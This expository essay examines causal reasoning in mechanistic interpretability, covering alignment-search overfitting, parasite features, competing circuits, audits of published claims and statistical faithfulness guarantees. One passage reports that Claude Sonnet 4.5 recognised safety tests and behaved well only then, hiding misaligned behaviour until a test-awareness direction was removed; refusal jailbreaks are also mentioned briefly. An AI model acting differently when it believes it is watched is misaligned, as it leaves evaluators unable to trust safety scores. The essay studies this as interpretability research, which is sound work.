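2. Let the map turn state 1 into the pair (1, 1), state 2 into (2, 2), and so on. Either number identifies the whole state, so we can read V from the first number and everything else from the second.
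3. To swap V, copy the first number from the source. If the base is (0, 0) and the source is (1, 1), this gives the pair (4, 1), which no input produces.
4. Work out the algorithm's answer for that pair. V is now 1, so the answer is 1. Let the map turn (4, 1) back into any unused state for which the network outputs 1, such as h = (2, 0).

There are 12 such mixed pairs, and infinitely many states produce each answer, so we can give each pair its own state. Interchange intervention accuracy is then 100%. But we computed A AND B ourselves when we wrote the map, and the network only retained information about the input and turned the state we had chosen into an output.

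The full proof does this layer by layer for an infinite list of inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe the result as an extreme form of overfitting, because building the map takes perfect knowledge of the network. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone could learn one from a limited number of examples.

### Perfect scores on untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues then tried to learn such maps with distributed alignment search, but replaced its rotation with a small reversible neural network that they could make more or less powerful.

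The first test used the puzzle of the two pairs and a three-layer network. Linear maps were much less accurate in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which would normally suggest where the network keeps the results of the comparisons. The more powerful maps were nearly perfect in every layer, so their accuracy no longer indicated a location. The most powerful map was over 80% accurate even on a network with random weights, which had learned nothing.

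The other test used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million weights on the task with two names. The proposed algorithm chooses the answer using one inner variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the models with 160 and 410 million weights learned the task. Yet powerful maps scored 100% on models of every size when the weights were random.

The theorem doesn't cover these random models, because they don't solve the task. Here the map itself must have learned the task, much as a strong probe can learn random labels. Random weights still produce different activations for different sentences, so a map can extract the order of the names from the activations and then change those activations to values that make the model output the right name. A perfect score therefore gives no evidence that the model computes anything like the algorithm.

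The maps did not always work in practice. One algorithm for the puzzle copies the first object and computes the answer from that copy and the other objects. It scored about 50% with every map, which Sutter and colleagues say was probably because their maps were too small. The map for the task with names also failed on test sentences with names that had not appeared in its training.

### Two circuits and two algorithms in the toy network

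A network can have multiple explanations even without contrived maps. In a 2025 paper cited by Sutter and colleagues, Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed that several algorithms can fit one network and that one algorithm can fit different parts of it. Both happen in the toy network, which is small enough for us to check every case.

Suppose we look for circuits by keeping some of the units M, B and R, setting the others to zero, and checking whether the output is still right on both inputs. Six of the eight possible sets pass. Two of these are minimal, meaning that we can't remove anything more: M alone and B alone. B alone passes because it is a backup unit that takes over when M is zero. So two circuits with no unit in common both reproduce the network's behaviour, although B does nothing in a normal run.

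There are also at least two algorithms:

| Algorithm | V corresponds to | Swaps that match |
|---|---|---|
| V ← X, Y ← V | M and B together | 4 of 4 |
| V ← X, Y ← V OR X | M alone | 4 of 4 |

The stored value V always determines the output in the first algorithm, but in the second it makes no difference when the input is 1. Both claims are true, and they don't contradict each other because V stands for different units in each algorithm.

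### Allowing only linear maps

The obvious response to the theorem is to forbid the maps that cause the problem. Most researchers already allow only rotations or other linear maps, and the Pythia results give some support for this. The model with 410 million weights began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. A powerful map scored almost perfectly from the start of training, while the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly as the model learned.

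Sutter and colleagues found this suggestive but could not use it to justify the restriction to linear maps. Linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the model, so they too may have learned part of it. The restriction also assumes that networks store information linearly, and some don't. Sutter and colleagues mention days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers arranged along a helix. The dilemma in the paper's title is that a researcher who allows only linear maps may miss such variables, while one who allows any map can find variables that don't exist.

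### When gender seems to set the verb

The 2026 paper *Parasite Features* shows that linear maps can also mislead. It starts with an English language model that correctly writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. It then adds a unit that records whether the subject is a man or a woman. The unit has no outgoing connections, so the new model gives the same answers as the old one on every text.

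Let g be the new unit's activation and n the activation along the direction that controls the verb. The model writes a plural verb if n is above 0. For "the man", let g = −3 and n = −1, and for "the woman", g = 3 and n = −1. We patch from the woman's sentence into the man's along the direction halfway between g and n. The sentences differ by 6 in g and do not differ in n, so the patch adds 3 to each. The man's sentence ends up with g = 0 and n = 2, and the model writes "are". The subject's gender appears to decide whether the verb is plural, although g is not connected to anything.

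The paper calls such a combination a parasite feature. It combines one direction that separates the inputs with another that controls the output, although the model doesn't connect the two. In the earlier example from Makelov, Lange and Nanda, the second direction was dormant in normal runs. Here the model uses it all the time to choose verbs, so a check for dormant parts would miss the problem.

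If the new unit were −1 or 1, the same patch would add only 1 to n, leaving it at 0, on the boundary. A rotation cannot enlarge the change, so it needs inputs that are already far apart. Other linear maps can enlarge it, so they produce parasites more easily. The paper proves that both kinds of map can produce parasites, but the conditions are stricter for rotations.

No real model has a unit added for the purpose, but gender and verb number both have directions in ordinary models. The researchers trained maps to make a woman as the subject produce a plural verb, using rotations and a slightly larger class of maps that also stretch two of the dimensions. In Pythia-1b, the larger class had strong effects across layers, and stronger ones than rotations. For two other models, we can convert the scores into the factor by which a swap multiplied the odds of the intended verb form, at the best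 layer:

| Model | Rotation | Rotation and stretching |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 13 | 12 |
| Qwen2-1.5b | 8 | 17 |

In GPT-2 medium, the restriction to rotations gave no protection. For comparison, a map for the real link between the grammatical number of subject and verb reached a factor of about 74.

This false algorithm is easy to expose without looking inside the model. If the model used plural verbs with female subjects, it would normally write "The woman next to the counter are", and it doesn't. A false algorithm is more dangerous when it gives the same answers as the model.

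### Carrying the one

The second task in *Parasite Features* is of this more dangerous kind. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and a plausible algorithm for this has a variable for whether to carry a one. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 has a carry, and 18 + 11 = 29 does not. If we replace the first sum's carry with the second's, the answer should become 81.

Rotations could not find a carry variable in this model. The larger class of maps could, and a researcher might have reported this as a discovery. Three further checks suggest that the variable was a parasite:

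- **Other amounts.** Carrying changes an answer by 10. But when the researchers trained maps to make the same signal change it by any other amount from 1 to 9, every one of them worked at least 96.6% of the time.
- **Deletion.** Removing the two dimensions that the map used lowered accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1% on average.
- **Geometry.** The researchers moved activations to many points in these two dimensions and recorded the outputs. Sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, but the output changed along the other. For real subject-verb agreement, the singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

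The test with other amounts is the most convincing, because nothing in the rules of addition connects a carry with a change of 7. The deletion test is weaker because the rest of the network may compensate, as the paper acknowledges. The drop of 0.3 points was slightly larger than the usual variation between random deletions, so the two dimensions may contribute slightly to performance. These tests don't rule out a carry variable in Llama, because it could be stored in a form that linear maps can't find.

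### Judging a description by what it predicts

Geiger and colleagues propose that we judge computational explanations by how well they generalise and what they predict. This would rule out some of the spurious maps. The map for the names task had learned facts about particular names, so it failed on new ones.

Success on new inputs is not enough to show that a causal description is correct. In another experiment from *Parasite Features*, Llama judged the sentiment of sentences like "The movie was excellent and pleasant". The researchers trained a map to make the topic control the answer, so that entertainment led to "positive" and food to "negative". They then tested it on nouns and adjectives that were not in the training data, such as "concert", "breakfast" and "splendid". Swapping the topic still made the intended answer 37 times more likely relative to the other one. The map had found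 real directions for topic and sentiment, and both generalised, but the connection between them was false.

A stricter test is whether the description's implications hold in an experiment unlike the ones used to find it. If Llama relied on the supposed carry variable, deleting it should have caused errors in many sums, but it didn't. This test is a better reply to the theorem than a ban on non-linear maps because it applies to any map, but researchers have to think of a suitable experiment in each case.

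### Finding where a description holds

A description may also be correct for some inputs and wrong for others, which an average score does not show. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) developed a way to find the inputs for which a description holds. They link two inputs if swapping the variable between them gives the predicted result in both directions. Then they look for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked, and train a classifier to recognise which new inputs belong to it.

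They demonstrated this on a version of GPT-2 small that they had trained to evaluate a logical formula with 99.7% accuracy. The model sees six symbols and answers "true" if

(o₁ AND o₂) OR o₃

where o₁ means that the third and fifth symbols differ, o₂ that the first and sixth differ, and o₃ that the second and fourth are the same. Each is true half the time. At one place in layer 7, distributed alignment search found a candidate for the final answer that scored about 78%. This is well above chance, but it's hard to know what to make of it.

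Li and colleagues found that the candidate worked for inputs where o₁ AND o₂ is false. For those inputs the answer is simply o₃, so a component that stores only o₃ looks as if it stores the answer. We can check that this explains the score. Suppose the component stores only o₃ and we swap it between random inputs:

- If o₃ is true in the source, which happens half the time, the output is true, as predicted.
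- If o₃ is false in the source, the prediction is right only when o₁ AND o₂ has the same value in both inputs. This happens with probability (3/4)² + (1/4)² = 5/8.

The expected score is 1/2 + 1/2 × 5/8, or 81%, close to the 78% Li and colleagues observed. The boundary between the two groups of inputs also showed that the description lacked a variable for o₁ AND o₂. When they added it, distributed alignment search found a nearly perfect match elsewhere in layer 7. Repeating the procedure on an earlier, partial match for this new variable then revealed o₁.

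This is a more useful response to an imperfect score than rejecting the algorithm or rounding the score up. But a description limited to certain inputs is also easier to satisfy. Among inputs where o₁ AND o₂ is false, "the answer is o₃" and "the answer is the whole formula" are equally accurate, and with few enough inputs almost any description will fit. So the claim has to include the group of inputs it covers. Li and colleagues also leave out every input the model gets wrong, so their descriptions don't cover its errors.

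### Is this like Markov equivalence?

The PC algorithm also returns several descriptions, in the form of a class of graphs that imply the same independences, because the evidence needed to choose between them is missing. The graphs predict different results for an experiment, and at most one of them is right. If records alone can't tell us whether smoke causes fire or fire causes smoke, we can light a fire and see whether smoke appears.

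Part of the surplus of explanations for neural networks is of the same kind. In the toy network, M alone and B alone both pass as circuits, but one recording of a normal run shows that M produces the output and B is at 0. The carry variable passed the swap test but did badly on the other tests. In these cases, further evidence counts against one of the explanations, and researchers can usually get that evidence because they have full access to the network.

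Other descriptions can be true of the same network at once because they differ only in their level of detail. Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm that solves the puzzle by comparing the first pair and then doing everything else in a single step. It leaves out one variable of the three-gate algorithm, so any network that implements the three-gate algorithm also implements this shorter one.

The two equality circuits are the hard case because further experiments can't favour either one. Every result in one set of variables can be translated into a result in the other. If an engineer built the second circuit with a separate wire for D₁, cutting that wire would not affect the answer, which is a good reason to describe that device with D₁ and D₂. But the directions in a network's residual stream have no separate wires. A researcher can change the first comparison while keeping either B₂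 or D₂ fixed, and neither choice is more natural. Whether the first comparison causes the answer therefore depends on which one the researcher keeps fixed.

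## How much can an experiment on a network establish?

Suppose researchers agree on how to divide a network into parts and run an experiment on one part. Joshi and colleagues argue that any claim they draw from the result should stay on the same rung of Pearl's ladder as the evidence. They apply this to a model that refuses some requests but that people can sometimes "jailbreak" with a cleverly written prompt that gets past the refusal.

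| Experiment | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Train a probe to predict refusals from a layer | Refusal is decodable from this layer | Whether the model computes refusal there |
| Change the layer's activations on many prompts and compare refusal rates | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it works on new jailbreaks |
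| Take one successful jailbreak and find a change to the activations that would have led to a refusal | This change would have caused a refusal in this run | What the change would do on other prompts |

Joshi and colleagues give sound advice about the limits of probing and steering. But they also hold that claims about what a model would have done on a particular prompt are largely unverifiable, which is harder to accept.

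### Can anyone check a counterfactual about a network?

Joshi and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They ask what the output would have been if layer 5 had contained the activations it has for "The Colosseum is in". They say that activation patching covers only the second of Pearl's three steps for answering such a counterfactual question (abduction, action and prediction), because researchers lack the structural model needed for the other two.

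Researchers do have that model, because it is the network's own program. Once they have recorded the input and the random seed, they have nothing left to infer by abduction. If the patched run gives "Rome", the model would have answered "Rome" with that patch. Joshi and colleagues partly accept this, since they count patching on a specific prompt as counterfactual evidence in the instructions for their audit of published claims.

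For activations, the third rung of Pearl's ladder, which covers counterfactuals about individual cases, is the easiest to reach. An average effect over many prompts is the average of the effects on single prompts, and it can hide them. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 prompts normally and 60 after steering. The steering may have added 20 refusals and changed nothing else. Or it may have reversed every decision, so that the model now refuses the 60 prompts it used to answer and answers the 40 it used to refuse. A medical trial could not distinguish these cases, but here the researcher only has to compare the list of prompts refused without steering to the list refused with it.

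The difficulty returns when the counterfactual is about a concept, such as whether a model would have admitted its mistake if it had been more honest. No variable in the program is called honesty, so somebody has to decide which activations to change. The same problem arises in the toy network if we ask what it would have output on input 1 if it had stored a 0 instead. The output would still have been 1 if "stored" refers to M alone, because of the backup, but 0 if it refers to M and B together. Both calculations are exact, but they answer different questions that are worded the same way in English.

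Joshi and colleagues point out that if the honest examples in a data set are also the formal ones, a direction that separates honest from dishonest text could equally well be labelled "formality". We can compute exactly what happens when we add this direction and still not know whether we made the model more honest or more formal. To find out, we would need examples such as formal lies and casual truths.

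This part of their argument still holds, and so does their point that a researcher must state what stays fixed. For example, whether a name mover head was necessary for an answer depends on whether the backup heads are allowed to respond. But both points concern what the counterfactual means. Once someone has specified it in terms of activations, a computer can evaluate it.

### Two audits of published claims

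Joshi and colleagues also tried to measure how often published claims go beyond their evidence. They collected 186 claims from 50 papers. A language model, under human oversight, rated both the rung of each claim's method and the rung its wording suggests. Probing counted as rung one and most patching as rung two. The wording "correlates with" counted as rung one, "mediates" as rung two, and "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" as rung three.

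The wording ranked above the method in 53.5% of claims. The rate was almost the same in abstracts as in the rest of the papers, so lack of space does not explain the strong language.

This figure depends heavily on the rater. When seven language models rated the same claims with the same instructions, the figure ranged from 34% to 66%. All seven agreed about the wording of only 34% of the claims. The raters ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". Joshi and colleagues' checklist for other researchers puts "encodes" on rung one, although their audit put it on rung three.

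The ladder is also a poor measure of some of these claims. Writing "the circuit" may imply that there is no other. More evidence about what would have happened on particular prompts would not establish this, because a second circuit might do the same job. Joshi and colleagues agree elsewhere in their paper that going from "a circuit" to "the circuit" is not a mismatch of rungs. Their audit is reasonable evidence that the field has no settled vocabulary for causal claims, which is how they interpret it, but weak evidence about how many findings are overstated.

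Lin and Liu examined whether researchers state the assumptions that would make their evidence point to one cause rather than another. They chose ten papers from four areas of interpretability, and one person coded them. None had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. In eight of the ten, the researchers relied at least partly on a score such as circuit faithfulness where they should have stated assumptions.

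Two people then coded another 30 papers and again found no such section. This adds little evidence, because they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, and an abstract seldom shows which sections a paper contains. They also disagreed often. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions and 0.43 on whether it substituted a score for them. Either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers made this substitution, depending on how one settles the disagreements.

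The coding of the original ten seems too harsh in at least one case. It records no test that could have counted against Wang and colleagues' claims about the circuit for Mary and John, but they tested whether the circuit was complete and reported sets of heads for which it failed that test.

### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu want interpretability to copy a habit from economics, where researchers who claim a causal effect are expected to explain early on why their data can reveal it. They ask for five things:

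1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only about an association.
2. If it is causal, name the strategy for identifying the cause, such as activation patching.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing each one.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusions change if it is false, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss what remains of the conclusions if the main assumptions fail.

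Suppose a researcher sets M to 0 in the toy network on input 1, sees that the output stays at 1, and concludes that M plays no part. The researcher is assuming that no other unit takes over, and could test this by checking whether any other unit changes when M is set to 0. The test would show that B goes from 0 to 1.

The fourth requirement matters most here, since a researcher could list the assumption and never check it. Lin and Liu give a real case where a check would have helped. Researchers who used sparse autoencoders often treated the resulting features as the model's basic units. In 2025 Leask and colleagues trained autoencoders of different sizes on the same model and found that about a third of the features in a larger one were missing from a smaller one. Basic units should not depend so much on a size the researcher chose. Anyone who had written the assumption down could have thought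 of this test.

One objection is that such sections would turn into boilerplate. Lin and Liu accept the risk and want reviewers to look for real tests. Another objection is that interpretability is engineering and doesn't need the standards of causal science. Lin and Liu reply that engineers can avoid the requirement by not making causal claims.

### Judging methods by their results

Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) make the best case for the engineering view in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Their team at Google DeepMind has given up complete reverse-engineering of networks as its main goal. It now chooses "proxy tasks", which have measurable results and should show progress towards making advanced AI safe. A proxy task is good if success at it would change your mind about whether you had made progress.

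In their leading example, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the rate had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests, and behaved well when it recognised one. When researchers subtracted a direction for this recognition from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. People deciding whether to trust a model need to know that a score of 0% is misleading, but they don't need proof that the researchers found the only direction involved, or a complete account of how the model recognises a test.

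Nanda and colleagues also describe a mistake they made. They spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, and measured progress by how closely a small number of features could reproduce a model's activations. The scores improved, but nobody knew how much a somewhat smaller error mattered. They learned more from testing the prediction that probes built on these features would work better on unfamiliar data, which turned out to be mostly false. Testing a method on a practical task can refute a belief about it, which improving its reconstruction score cannot do.

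Joshi and colleagues reply that we can generalise from success on one task only if it rules out explanations that would work for that task and fail elsewhere. Subtracting the direction may have stopped Sonnet 4.5 from recognising tests, so that it behaved more as it would with real users. But it may also have made the model behave worse in general, in which case the 8% would partly be an effect of the intervention. Comparing the subtraction with other changes of the same size would help to separate these causal explanations.

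*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a mostly favourable review of the pragmatic approach, makes the related criticism that Nanda and colleagues don't explain how a researcher would notice if a proxy task stopped tracking the real goal.

Both sides cite the failure of the autoencoder probes. Joshi and colleagues think it shows the need for a theory of when a feature is identifiable, because such a theory would have made the failure predictable. However, a practical test revealed the failure, and they acknowledge that predicting such failures remains future work. So the pragmatists have the better record so far at finding out that a method doesn't work, but they still need causal reasoning to decide where else they can rely on a method that works.

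### Finding a fact and changing it

A correct answer to one causal question can also be useless for another. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) studied two things that researchers did with facts in language models. One was to locate a fact by causal tracing, a form of denoising. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model assigned "Seattle" a probability of 0.923, which fell to 0.001 when the researchers added random noise to the words "The Space Needle". They then restored the original activations in a few neighbouring layers at a time and measured how much of the probability came back.

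The other was to edit a fact with ROME, whose developers had used causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. If tracing is a good way to choose the layer, an edit should work best on facts that tracing locates in the edited layer.

Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion weights. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

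These percentages need some care because ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the high scores are themselves evidence against the original reasoning, because edits succeeded even in layers where tracing found little sign of the fact.

This doesn't make the tracing results wrong. Tracing identifies where restoring an activation brings back a lost answer, while someone editing the network wants to know where changing the weights can produce a new one. In the toy network, restoring B has no effect because B is 0 on both inputs. But if we edit B by replacing its equation with B = −X, the network's output on input 1 changes to 1 − 1 = 0.

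Hase and colleagues then changed the editing task to resemble tracing. The model received the noisy prompt, and the edit had to make it give the true answer. The tracing results predicted success on this task to some extent, but the choice of layer was still a much better predictor. Someone who wants to edit a model should therefore test edits directly.

### From tested prompts to new ones

Even when an experiment answers the right question, its result may not hold on other prompts. Joshi and colleagues cite studies in which edited facts reverted when somebody rephrased the prompt and probes failed on a different kind of data.

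Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out when a causal effect measured in one population also applies to another, a property they call transportability. In the toy network, the average effect of setting M to 1 instead of 0 depends on the share of inputs that are 1. An experimenter who has measured the effect on both inputs can calculate the average for any mixture. If they had tested only input 1, where M makes no difference, they would expect no effect on input 0 either.

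Nobody can test a language model on every kind of prompt, so Hume's problem of induction remains. Random sampling reduces it for prompts from a population that the researcher has defined. Asiaee therefore treats every reported score as an estimate of an average over a stated set of inputs and a stated set of interventions. If each result lies between 0 and 1, then with n random tests the estimate is within

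√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the true average, except with probability δ. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. An error of at most 5 percentage points then takes 738 tests, and an error of at most 1 point takes about 18,400.

The formula holds only if the researcher chooses n in advance. In practice, people look at the results as they come in and may stop when the score looks good. We can think of Asiaee's solution as a bet. For each possible value of the true average, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 dollar and bets against that value. If the value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. So we can stop whenever we like and reject any value against which the gambler has reached 20 dollars.

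For example, suppose we want to show that a score is above 90% and every test has succeeded. If the gambler starts with one dollar and stakes half a dollar for each dollar held, each success multiplies the money by 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.9) = 1.05. The money passes 20 dollars after 62 successes in a row.

This reduces the number of tests needed for a guarantee. Asiaee applied it to the task about Mary and John, copying a circuit's activations from normal runs into altered ones. For a circuit of 13 heads, 102 tests were enough to guarantee that it recovers at least 90% of the normal behaviour on average, while the method that doesn't adapt to the data needed 1,875. But a circuit of only 3 heads met the same standard after 110 tests, so the guarantee is no reason to call either of them "the circuit".

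The result also depends on the interventions. In another experiment, Asiaee took a network that classifies handwritten digits, cut one layer from 512 units to 256, and tested whether the smaller network still matched the original when units' values were swapped between images. The table shows how often they matched when each remaining unit had a 10% or a 50% chance of being swapped.

| How the layer was reduced | 10% chance | 50% chance |
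|---|---|---|
| Dropping the units that vary least | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| Merging units | 98.4% | 55.9% |
| Dropping units at random | 95.4% | 52.1% |

All three smaller networks could be certified as at least 90% faithful under the mild swaps, but none could under the severe ones. A faithfulness score therefore means little without a description of the interventions used to measure it.

Searching through many components also raises the risk of false positives. If somebody tests all 144 heads of GPT-2 small at the 5% level, about seven will seem to matter by chance even if none does. Asiaee suggests dividing the permitted error rate by the number of candidates as one remedy. Asiaee also notes that all these guarantees concern estimation. They don't establish that the researcher chose the right variables or the right measure.

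An average can also hide rare failures. Suppose steering makes a model refuse all of 1,000 randomly chosen harmful requests. At 95% confidence, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million requests. This limit holds only for requests like those in the sample, and people trying to jailbreak a model will look for untested prompts.
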